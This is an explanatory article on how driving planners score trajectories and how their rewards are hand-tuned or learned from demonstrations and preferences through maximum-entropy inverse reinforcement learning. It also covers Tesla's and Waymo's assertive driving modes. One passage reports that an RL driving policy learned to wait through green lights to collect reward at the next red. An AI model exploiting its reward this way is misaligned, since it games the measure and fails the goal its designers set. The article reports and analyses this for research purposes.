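# Learning the reward of a driving planner from demonstrations and human preferences

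## What a driving planner's reward is and why people try to learn it

The planner of an automated vehicle is the software that decides where the vehicle goes over the next few seconds. It takes in the map, the route, and the positions and speeds of other road users, and produces a trajectory, which is a timed sequence of positions, headings and speeds for the vehicle to follow. Many planners generate a set of candidate trajectories and score each one with a reward function, a rule that gives each trajectory a number, where higher is better. Engineers often reverse the sign and call the rule a cost function.

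The reward function determines much of how the vehicle drives, including how closely it follows the car ahead and how hard it brakes. Engineers have usually written it by hand and adjusted it until the driving looked right. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also tried to learn it from data, mostly from recordings of people driving.

### How a planner uses its reward

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that Motional drove on the Las Vegas Strip. In a typical scene, its first module generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the route, with accelerations ranging from hard braking at 5 m/s² to moderate speeding up at 1.5 m/s². A safety filter removes the candidates that could end in a collision. A scoring model rates the rest, and the car's low-level controller follows the one with the highest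 score. The planner then repeats the process from the car's new position.

A very simple planner can drive well if it scores its options well. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that considers only 15 candidate plans, which combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions across the lane. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep their current speed and direction, then scores the results for rule compliance, progress and comfort and follows the best. A single target speed had made the car aggressive in some scenes and too slow in others, so the planner uses the scores to choose a speed each time it plans. A hybrid version won the 2023 challenge on nuPlan, a benchmark with scenes drawn from 1,300 hours of recorded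 driving.

To score a candidate, the planner first measures it. Engineers call these measurements features. Motional's include the largest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt) and the time-to-collision, meaning the seconds left before the car would hit another road user. The simplest reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R(\tau) = w_1 f_1(\tau) + w_2 f_2(\tau) + \dots + w_n f_n(\tau)$$

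Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $f_i(\tau)$ is its *i*-th feature, and the fixed weight $w_i$ sets how much that feature raises or lowers the reward.

Suppose a car is approaching a slow delivery van from behind and the planner has two candidate trajectories. In one the car holds its speed and brakes late, and in the other it slows early. The features are the distance covered in four seconds, the largest jerk, and the number of seconds by which time-to-collision falls below three. An engineer has set their weights to +0.1 per metre, −0.5 per m/s³ of jerk and −2 per second of shortfall.

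| Candidate | Distance (m) | Largest jerk (m/s³) | Shortfall (s) | Score at 0.1 per metre | Score at 0.4 per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake late | 40 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Ease off early | 30 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 11.5 |

When the reward for distance is 0.1 points per metre, the car eases off behind a van. Test riders complain that it is slow to pull away from green lights, so the engineer raises the weight to 0.4. The car then pulls away briskly, but it also starts braking late behind vans. The planner prefers braking late to easing off once a metre is worth more than 0.35 points, and testing at traffic lights would not have revealed that threshold.

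Current planners often multiply some terms so that a good score on one cannot make up for a serious failure on another. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) chooses between the trajectories of two planners. It averages each trajectory's scores for time-to-collision, progress and comfort with weights of 7, 5 and 2, then multiplies the average by further scores, including those for avoiding collisions, staying on drivable road and driving in the right direction. A zero on any of these three makes the total zero. A grazing contact still scores close to one, though, so Mosaic also needs a separate check that rejects any trajectory with a predicted at-fault collision in the next two seconds.

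Reward functions are also used in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the vehicle observes to what it does. It receives a reward at each step, and the score of a whole drive is the sum of these rewards. A faulty reward can do only limited damage when a planner uses it to choose among 15 sensible candidates, but an RL policy tries many kinds of behaviour over millions of simulated steps and is much more likely to find odd behaviour that the faulty reward scores highly.

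### Why tuning by hand is hard

The van example is invented, but the pattern is a common complaint. Phan-Minh and colleagues describe manual tuning as painstaking because an improvement in one area often causes regressions elsewhere. Fan, Xia and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that engineers needed thousands of driving scenarios or more to draw a conclusion about a single set of parameters. Engineers usually tuned on simple scenes before moving to harder ones, where the old settings often failed and they had to start again. Features also overlap, so two weights can affect the same behaviour. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) examined how one planner's weights affected each part of its cost. All the weights seemed to act at once on the part that penalises curvature,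 and none dominated, so an engineer would have no obvious weight to adjust.

Time-to-collision is measured in seconds, jerk in metres per second cubed, and collisions in whole numbers, so a weighted sum of them needs an exchange rate between units. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found this problem even within a single feature, since the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, time spent dealing with police and courts, and possibly jail. Measuring progress as the share of the route completed also causes trouble, because it gives the same average to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. The researchers would much rather ride with the second. They suggest money as a common unit, and note that the US Department of Transportation already valued a statistical life at 11.6 million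 US dollars in 2020. It is harder to put a price on the fright a passenger feels when the driver brakes late.

The weight on one term of a reward means little except in relation to the other terms. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) note in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that whether the fixed collision penalty in many rewards is severe depends entirely on the size of the other terms. The reward that came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts two points when the car moves fully onto the pavement, so mounting the kerb cancels out two metres of progress. Because the term measures the change in overlap with the pavement, the car regains the two points when it returns to the road.

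A policy trained with RL can learn to exploit such oddities. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a popular driving policy whose reward includes a term for travelling at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so the policy sometimes learned to stay stopped through the green and collect its reward at the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

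How much of this depends on finding the right weights is less clear than the complaints suggest. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that changing the weights in its planner's reward had only a minor effect on a benchmark of hard scenes, while removing whole terms hurt noticeably, progress most of all. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a policy trained on safety terms alone had a driving score of 72.0, which rose to 82.4 with progress and 85.3 with comfort added. Evidence from racing suggests a larger role for the weights. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote the reward functions, and changing only the weights could bring nearly all of them, including ones that had trained poor drivers, into almost perfect correlation with a good one, though drivers retrained on the new weights could still fall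 short. In some planners, the choice of features seems to matter at least as much as the weights. However, a benchmark average can hide changes in driving, since it can stay flat while a car swaps one fault for another.

Designing a better reward by hand is also a viable alternative to learning one. Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's reward with one based only on the share of the route completed. It is reduced while the car breaks a soft rule such as the speed limit, and a collision ends the drive. The car can complete at most 100% of a route, so it gains no reward by waiting at lights. With the usual small training batches, Roach's reward led to a driving score of 34 and the new reward to 21. With batches four times as large, the new reward reached 38 and Roach's fell to 2. On nuPlan, Le Large and colleagues set a new record in April 2026 with their hand-set weights.

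In both results, the reward resembles the metric used to test it. The simple reward was designed to have the same optimum as CARLA's driving score, and Le Large and colleagues modelled their scoring function on nuPlan's metric, which is a weighted average multiplied by penalties. A hand-made reward can score very well on a similar hand-made metric whether or not either captures what passengers and other road users want.

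### What a review of published rewards found

Knox and colleagues, from Bosch, Sony AI and the University of Texas at Austin, made the most direct attempt to answer that question. They reviewed 19 papers on RL for driving, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten in detail with help from the people who wrote them.

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded heuristics, meaning ways of driving that usually lead to good results, rather than the results themselves. They rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. Each of these is wrong in some scenes. A penalty on lane changes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Researchers add such terms because they speed up learning, and known methods can add them without changing which policy is best. Eight of the thirteen papers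 were examined in detail, and none of the eight described separating the heuristics from the true goal or guaranteed that the best policy would stay the same.

Knox and colleagues also compared two drives, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those scored the crash higher. A reward that Jianyu Chen and colleagues used in 2019 shows how this can happen. It subtracts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so a car that stays parked until the 50-second limit loses 50 points, and a car that drives off and crashes scores higher. None of the nine rewards, including the two that didn't score the crash higher, required safer driving than the review's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

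These were research rewards for simulators, and one was for a racing game, so the figures are weak evidence about the cars that companies put on the road. Low collision penalties also had a purpose, because a heavy penalty can teach a policy that still crashes constantly to stop moving altogether. Knox and colleagues accept this, but answer that the penalty could start small and grow to its true value as the policy improves. That seems right, but someone must first work out the true value, and judging by the review, few people had tried.

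The third finding is that the teams behind all eight papers that described how the reward was designed had used trial and error. They wrote down a reward, trained a policy, looked at how it drove, changed the weights or features, and repeated this until they were satisfied. A reward designed this way fits the scenes, learning algorithm and length of training that the team happened to use, and nobody knows how it behaves elsewhere. The review's papers date from 2020 or before, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) still describes weighted sums as hard to tune and liable to put comfort or efficiency ahead of safety. It adds that rewards written by language models have the same problem, because they also combine everything into a single number.

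### Learning the reward instead

People who cannot write down the right reward weights may still be able to demonstrate good driving. A demonstration is a recording of a human driving, used as an example of good behaviour. Imitation learning, in the narrow sense, trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions directly, without a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour a good choice, and a planner or RL then uses that reward to choose actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026), a Stanford textbook that calls the first method behaviour cloning, explains the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A robot that copies an expert's turns has nothing to copy at an intersection the expert never visited. With IRL, it could learn that the expert prefers roads with higher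 speed limits and fewer stop signs, and apply that preference to streets that appear in no recording.

There is some evidence that learned weights work better than hand-tuned ones. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) reports that a planner with a learned cost function stayed closer to recorded human drives and failed less often in simulation than the same planner with hand-tuned weights. The paper also warns that the learned weights, although they improved the planner's driving, may not be the ones human drivers use, which makes them unsuitable for other planners.

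Knox and colleagues were cautious about learned rewards for two reasons. First, most methods learn only the weights on features that an engineer has chosen, so the reward leaves out any feature the engineer didn't think of. Neural networks that build their own features might avoid this. Second, there is no apparent way to check a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and nobody knows the true reward for driving. They considered it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly where safety is at stake, and proposed applying the same tests that the hand-made rewards had failed.

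A learned reward can draw on three sources. The first is demonstrations, which are plentiful because any instrumented car can record them, but they show what drivers did, including bad habits such as tailgating. The second is comparisons. Researchers show people two or more trajectories, ask which is better, and fit a reward that agrees with their answers. This lets people ask for a kind of driving that they do not practise themselves. The third and newest source is the judgment of a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and can answer questions about a driving scene. It can provide far more judgments than any panel of people, but they are useful only if they are sound.

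All three replace an engineer's guess at the weights with evidence of what people did or preferred. This could remove some of the errors described in this section, especially in the relative weights that teams set by trial and error. It could also introduce new errors. The learned reward may copy the bad habits of the recorded drivers, the data may fit several rewards equally well, and the scores may make no sense in situations the data never covered.

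## Choosing what to learn from: how people drive or how they say a car should drive

Anyone who wants to learn a driving reward must first decide what counts as evidence of good driving. Recordings show what people do, while surveys, ratings and comparisons show what they say they want. Economists call the first revealed preferences and the second stated preferences. They often trust revealed preferences more, because people bear the consequences of their choices but can state an opinion without acting on it. That argument is weaker for driving, because many drivers disapprove of things they do themselves. Someone who speeds may still dislike riding with another driver who speeds.

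### What drivers condemn and what they admit

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, surveys drivers every year on what they think of risky driving and how often they do it. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports the answers that 2,699 licensed drivers from a nationally representative panel gave in the summer of 2025.

| Behaviour | Call it very or extremely dangerous | Did it at least once in the past 30 days | Did it fairly often or regularly |
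|---|---|---|---|
| Driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 48% | 48% | 13% |
| Driving 10 mph over the limit on a residential street | 61% | 37% | 7% |
| Running a light that had just turned red | 78% | 28% | 2% |
| Switching lanes quickly or following very closely | 90% | 22% | 2% |
| Holding a phone and talking | 69% | 32% | 4% |
| Reading a text or email | 91% | 38% | 5% |
| Typing a text or email | 93% | 28% | 3% |

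Where the first two figures in a row add up to more than 100%, some drivers must both condemn the behaviour and do it. That group is at least 29% of drivers for reading messages and at least 12% for tailgating and quick lane changes, which the survey combined in one question. For speeding on freeways, there could be no overlap, because the half who call it dangerous might all avoid doing it.

So the survey contains two different problems. Drivers nearly all agree that reading at the wheel is dangerous, and more than a third do it anyway. On freeway speeding they disagree with each other, and asking for their opinions would not give a learned reward a clear target. (Even so, 83% thought that the people important to them would disapprove of it.)

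These self-reported figures are probably too low. Zhang and Steinbach warn that people may underreport behaviour that looks bad, and 91% of the same drivers said that others in their neighbourhood drive too fast on freeways at least sometimes. The drivers also judged themselves favourably, with 78% thinking they drove more safely than others and 1% thinking they drove less safely.

Drivers' phone use can affect what a planner learns from them. A driver reading a message may brake late or drift within the lane. A recording of the car's position shows the late braking but not the phone, so a learning algorithm will treat the delay as deliberate.

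### What passengers prefer

The survey asked about human driving, and people might want something else from an automated car. Much of the work on learning a driving style from demonstrations has assumed that people want the car to drive as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption with 15 students in a simple simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals.

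Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of it in four styles: their own recorded driving, another participant's driving, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded. The students did not know that their own driving was among the four, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that students would not recognise it. The researchers then compared all the styles on one scale, a defensiveness score that averaged measures such as the gap to the car ahead, the braking distance and the turning speed.

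Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, but they thought they were choosing their own. On each task, between 80% and 93% of them preferred the style they judged closest to their own driving. But between 46% and 67% picked the wrong style as their own, and the defensiveness of the style they thought was their own correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving. One student, watching a replay of their own drive, complained that the car "gave a lot of room", more than the student would have left.

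The result varied across students and tasks. Nine of the 15 students preferred a different style on at least one of the four tasks, and the difference in defensiveness was significant on only two. On another task, where a slowing car forced a lane change, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The simulator also didn't move, so the students may have driven faster in it than they would on a road.

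Later research supports this. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports that Florida Atlantic University researchers surveyed 352 people, without giving them a ride of any kind, and that most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who already trusted AI and self-driving cars were the exception, and wanted a car that matched their own driving.

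Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 14 people in a simulator with a real car cabin on a moving platform. The participants drove a motorway route themselves, then rode in an automated car and adjusted its settings until they were comfortable. The automated driving they settled on was slower and smoother than their own, with longer gaps and a position closer to the centre of the lane. Some of these differences may come from the software rather than the participants' preferences. For example, no setting controlled lane position, so the participants can't have chosen it.

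A study on a real road partly contradicts this. For *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style* (2023), Vasile, Seitz and colleagues recruited 42 Mercedes-Benz employees who did not work on driver assistance. The participants drove out along a motorway near Stuttgart as they normally would, then demonstrated on the way back how they would want an automated car to drive. The researchers scored both halves from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), using top speed, gaps to the car ahead and time spent above the speed limit. Normal driving averaged 0.38 and the demonstrations 0.36, which is not a significant difference.

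The same people then rode the route as passengers in a car that drove defensively and kept to the speed limit. A safety driver supervised it, and the team presented its ordinary assistance software as a more advanced system. On a comfort scale from −3 to 3, the 23 participants who drove much like the car rated it 2.26 on average, and the 19 who drove more aggressively rated it 1.83. Safety ratings were unrelated to the difference in driving style.

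Both groups were comfortable, and because they were different people, the more aggressive drivers may just be harder to please. Still, this result gives little support to the idea that passengers always want more caution than they show when driving. The literature that Vasile and colleagues reviewed is also mixed, including two studies in which both aggressive and defensive drivers preferred a defensive style and one in which participants preferred their own style.

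Simulator passengers may choose a calmer style than their own, and believe it is theirs, because the same manoeuvre feels sportier from the passenger seat. Vasile and colleagues asked people to rate their own driving on a five-point scale from calm to sporty, and then to rate it as someone sitting beside them would. The average rose from 2.62 to 2.90. If so, a car has to drive a little more gently than its owner to feel the same, which would favour a modest adjustment rather than a very cautious car. The samples are small, though, and apart from the questionnaire's respondents they consist of students, a carmaker's staff and 14 people in Germany.

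### How a habit becomes the optimum

Inverse reinforcement learning fits the reward to the demonstrations, so a bad habit that most demonstrators share gets a good score.

Take a road with a limit of 65 mph and a reward that depends only on speed:

$$R(v) = -(v - v^*)^2$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed and $v^*$, which the algorithm has to learn, is the speed at which the reward is highest. With a reward of this shape, the usual fit sets $v^*$ to the average of the demonstrated speeds. Suppose the speed limit is 65 mph, and 60 drivers keep to 65 while 40 drive at 75. The average is 69 mph, so driving at the limit scores −16 and driving 4 mph over it scores 0, and the planner will speed on an empty road.

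None of the 100 drivers chose 69 mph. In the master's thesis *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Delft University of Technology, 2026), Koev describes this as a general problem. A single reward fitted to a mixture of calm and aggressive drivers typically becomes an arbitrary average that represents neither group.

An engineer could try to prevent this by adding the speed limit as a feature. But the algorithm would learn the feature's weight from the same drivers, and every driver who breaks the limit to save a minute is evidence that the limit matters less than the minute. Following distance has the same problem. If drivers often leave short gaps, the algorithm learns a low weight for the gap, and the planner may apply that weight on a wet road, where the same drivers would have left more room. To prevent this, the engineer would need a feature that distinguishes wet roads from dry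 ones.

A habit shifts the learned reward more when it makes up more of the recorded driving. In the AAA survey, 13% of drivers said they drove 15 mph over the limit on freeways fairly often or regularly, and 2% said they ran red lights that often. Speeding is therefore likely to shift the reward more than running red lights, although drivers consider it less dangerous.

Copying bad habits is useful when researchers train models of human drivers to fill simulators with realistic traffic. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, value imitation learning for this purpose because it reproduces the patterns in recordings of everyday driving. A simulated driver who never tailgates would be a poor test for an automated car. Copying bad habits becomes a problem when a team uses the same recordings to decide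 how its own car should drive.

### Choosing and cleaning the demonstrations

The simplest remedy is to record better drivers. This assumes that a team can recognise good drivers and that those drivers can drive the way the team wants. Briefly's *Driverless taxis are beginning to react like humans* mentions specialists who train Waymo's robotaxis by driving them. These specialists had to balance obeying traffic law with a second goal, which was probably speed of service, since WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* describes Waymo as struggling to reconcile the law with transporting customers efficiently. Someone still has to tell the specialists what to do when the two goals conflict, and that instruction is a guess, just as the engineer's choice of weight was.

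People may also be unable to demonstrate the driving they want. When Vasile and colleagues asked for a demonstration of ideal automated driving, participants drove almost exactly as they had before. Perhaps they already drove the way they wanted a car to drive. Alternatively, as Basu and colleagues suggest, people can easily demonstrate their own driving style but might not be able to demonstrate the one they would like as passengers.

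A second remedy is to filter the recordings, for example by discarding every stretch in which the gap to the car ahead falls below one second. The team has to write the criterion, so any bad habit that nobody thought to measure stays in the data. Filtering can also remove situations that the algorithm needs to learn. Drivers often accept short gaps when they merge into dense traffic, so a strict filter would leave few examples of merging.

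Down-weighting keeps all the recordings but counts the worse ones less. It needs a quality score for each driver or drive, which people can assign by hand. An algorithm could instead estimate the score by assuming that most drivers are good and unusual ones are unreliable. This estimate might reduce the influence of the 2% who often tailgate or weave, but it would not correct a bad habit that half of all drivers share, and it would treat an unusually careful driver as unreliable.

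Learning from takeovers uses the moments when a person supervising an automated car takes control. Each takeover suggests that the person's driving was better than the car's, so it serves as a comparison that costs the company little to collect. This method assumes that people intervene when the car drives badly and leave it alone when it drives well, but they also leave it alone when it shares their habits. For the Wall Street Journal report *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) interviewed a San Francisco resident who rolls through stop signs when she thinks it is safe and doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo that stops fully on a quiet street with nobody around. A supervisor like her would be unlikely to correct a rolling stop and might well override a full one.

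Koev's method keeps the mixed recordings and makes the choice explicit. It divides the reward into the car's own progress and its effect on the vehicles around it. The car learns the physical side of driving from the recordings, and the designer sets how considerate it should be. In three simulated environments, including a road intersection, Koev could steer the trained policy towards the chosen target. Because the designer has to pick the target, the method brings back some of the hand design that learning was supposed to replace. But a regulator can inspect a single setting more easily than a bias spread across thousands of recordings.

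A planner can also learn its reward from people's comparisons of trajectories instead of their demonstrations. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) gives two reasons for using comparisons: many robots are hard for people to operate, and what people prefer tends to differ from what they demonstrate. The second reason is more relevant to cars, since most adults can drive, but people can misjudge the risk in the trajectories they compare.

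### The case for driving like everyone else

Other road users rely on many of the human habits that have so far looked like contamination. Drivers expect a car at a four-way stop to go when its turn comes. If it waits for everyone else, they have to guess what it will do. Waymo has defended a more assertive style partly for this reason, saying that it helps the cars blend in and makes them more predictable, according to WDEF's summary. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told Bindley that overly passive vehicles disrupt traffic and that making them "confidently assertive" was necessary for expansion in San Francisco.

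Fortune (2015) reported that the head of Google's driverless car project considered its prototypes "a little more cautious than they need to be", and that human drivers had rear-ended them in 12 of their 16 minor accidents. Fortune suggested that excessive caution might have been responsible. That is possible, but 16 accidents is a very small sample, and the figure means little without knowing how often people rear-end ordinary cars in the same traffic.

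Stated preferences can also mislead, because people can ask for caution without accepting the delay it causes. A student who rides in a simulator for a few minutes isn't late for anything, and choosing the cautious answer on a questionnaire doesn't delay anyone. On a real motorway, ratings begin to reflect the delay. Of Vasile and colleagues' 42 participants, 16 did not choose the defensive car's style as one they would want. They were less comfortable than the others with how it reacted to speed limits, and they rated its choice of lane −1.21 on average, against 0.21 from the rest. Some of the dissatisfaction with lane choice came from people who wanted to move left and go faster.

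Paying passengers also provide evidence, since their choices reveal how they want a car to drive them. Bindley spoke to a customer who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos but until recently avoided them for trips downtown, because they were not agile enough and one had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now takes them there. Her choice involved spending money, unlike a questionnaire answer, and it reflected what she wants as a passenger, unlike a recording of her own driving. One customer proves little, but a company with millions of rides could study such choices properly, although they would still leave out the preferences of everyone outside the car.

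It seems sensible to use recordings of driving and people's stated preferences for different things. Recordings are good evidence of what other road users expect, such as how large a gap people leave for a merging car, but bad evidence of how much risk a car should accept or which laws it may bend, because many drivers disapprove of their own behavior on those questions. Ratings and comparisons are better suited to these trade-offs, provided that the people giving them see the delay caused by caution as well as the caution itself.

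### Rolling stops and assertive modes

Regulators have already had to judge cars that copy human habits. In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" function to a small group of drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software, which steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. Tesla told owners in a letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that the function let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without first stopping completely. Consumer Reports listed the conditions: clear visibility, speed limits below 30 mph on every road entering the intersection, and no other cars, pedestrians or bicycles detected. According to Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles due to self-driving system*, the driver also had to select a mode called Assertive.

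Tesla's engineers programmed this behaviour rather than having the software learn it. Many people do the same at empty junctions, and the engineers added a speed cap and a list of precautions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, met the company twice in January 2022, and Tesla then agreed to disable the function in a recall covering 53,822 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) records that Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it. The stated objection was that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

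That objection does not depend on where the behaviour came from, so it would apply equally to a car that had learned to roll through stop signs from recordings. The learned behaviour would be harder to fix, however. Tesla could remove a distinct function with a software update, whereas a learned reward has only a low value for stopping fully, which may be spread over several weights, and engineers would have to retrain it or add a fixed rule on top. Even after removing the function, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles in February 2023 over the same software's behaviour, and the examples again included not coming to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023).

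In October 2025, Tesla introduced a speed profile called Mad Max, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Reports of speeding and rolling stops soon followed, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. NHTSA asked Tesla for information. The agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas earlier that month, after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes involving Full Self-Driving (Claims Journal, 2025).

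Tesla deliberately chose to offer the profile, whatever mix of code and training produces its driving. That choice complicates the finding that people prefer a car that drives more calmly than they do, since Tesla evidently expected some customers to want the opposite. NHTSA responded that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. On that view, a preference for speed is the driver's own concern unless the police enforce the law.

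In 2025, San Francisco residents noticed that Waymo's cars had become less polite. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination, Your Waymo May Be Driving More Like a* (2025) described cars that began to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared it. Many human drivers do this, although it is technically against the rules. In September, police in nearby San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because California law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver.

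Ludwick told Bindley that Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, but the rules can conflict. For instance, a car should not cross a double yellow line, but it also should not obstruct traffic, so Waymos now cross the line to pass a stopped delivery truck, as a person would. The company denies intending rolling stops and says it designs its cars to stop fully.

It is less clear how Waymo made its cars more assertive. One pedestrian told Bindley he assumed the company had changed the programming, and Bindley confirms that it had been trying to make the cars more assertive. But Waymo (2023) describes its driving system as "ML-primary", meaning it relies mainly on machine learning. The change could therefore have come from new rules, new training data or a different reward, and Ludwick's published remarks do not settle which.

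Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. Bindley gives this figure alongside a total of 100 million driverless miles, but the cars drove many of those miles in their more cautious years, so the figure is weak evidence of how safe the newer style is. One Waymo began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian on a crosswalk had passed in front of it, and he preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly. Neither recordings of drivers nor a survey of passengers would have captured his view.

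## Fitting a reward to demonstrations with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

To turn recorded driving into reward weights, researchers have mostly used maximum-entropy IRL, which dates from 2008. It assumes that drivers choose better trajectories more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. It then searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

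### Matching the driver's features

The method builds on work from 2004, in which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed how to imitate an expert without knowing the expert's reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}_\pi[f]$$

where $f$ is the list of features of a drive and $w$ is the list of weights. A policy whose average features equal the driver's therefore earns the same reward as the driver, whatever the driver's weights are. An algorithm can aim for that match without ever finding out what the driver wanted.

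Matching is enough for imitation, but it does not determine a unique set of weights, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If every weight is zero, for instance, all driving scores the same, so the demonstrations count as optimal. Matching also does not determine a unique way of driving. A driver who always leaves a two-second gap has the same average gap as a policy that leaves one second half the time and three seconds the other half.

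Early methods chose among the possible weights by requiring the demonstration to score higher than every alternative by a margin. The margin was fixed or, in a later version, grew with how different the alternative was from the demonstration. This suits an expert who is always right, but real drivers are inconsistent, sometimes drive badly, and respond to things that no feature measures. If a driver brakes late once, a margin method has to look for weights under which braking late was clearly the best option.

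### The maximum-entropy distribution

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assigns a probability to every trajectory instead of picking a single best one. Many probability distributions match the driver's average features. The paper chooses the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This choice adds as few assumptions as possible about the driver beyond those averages.

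The formula follows from a standard piece of calculus. The entropy has to be as large as possible while the average features equal the driver's and the probabilities add up to one. Give the first condition the multipliers $w$ and the second the multiplier $\mu$, and set the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero:

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w \cdot f(\tau) + \mu = 0$$

Solving for $P(\tau)$ gives

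$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\,w \cdot f(\tau')}$$

The multipliers are the reward weights. The partition function $Z$ adds up the exponentials for all the trajectories the driver could have taken, so that the probabilities sum to one. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The size of the weights therefore matters as well as their ratio. A driver who nearly always takes the best option gets larger weights than an erratic driver with the same priorities.

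To find the weights, the algorithm maximises the log-likelihood of the demonstrations $\tau_d$, each of which has its own partition function because each scene offers different options:

$$L(w) = \sum_d \left[\, w \cdot f(\tau_d) - \log Z_d(w) \,\right]$$

$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_d \left[\, f(\tau_d) - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, f(\tau) \,\right]$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated features minus the features that the current weights predict. If the recorded drivers leave larger gaps than predicted, the difference for that feature is positive and its weight goes up. The gradient reaches zero when the predicted and demonstrated features match, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy lead to the same weights. The log-likelihood is also concave, so an algorithm that maximizes it cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

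Rawat and Rust show that a 2010 version of maximum-entropy IRL is nearly identical to the logit models that economists had long used to infer preferences from a series of choices. This version corrects a flaw in the 2008 original, which is biased towards risky behaviour because it assigns a probability to the whole course of events, including the parts determined by chance. The corrected version counts only the randomness in the driver's own actions. Most of the driving studies below avoid the issue by treating the response of other traffic to each trajectory as known.

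### One choice worked by hand

Suppose a driver comes up behind a cyclist and has three options: stay behind (A), wait a moment and pass with some room (B), or squeeze past at once (C). Each has a delay in seconds and a closeness score, where 1 is a very close pass. The driver chooses B.

| Candidate | Delay | Closeness | Probability at zero weights | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
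| A: hang back | 3 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| B: wait, then pass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| C: squeeze past | 0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

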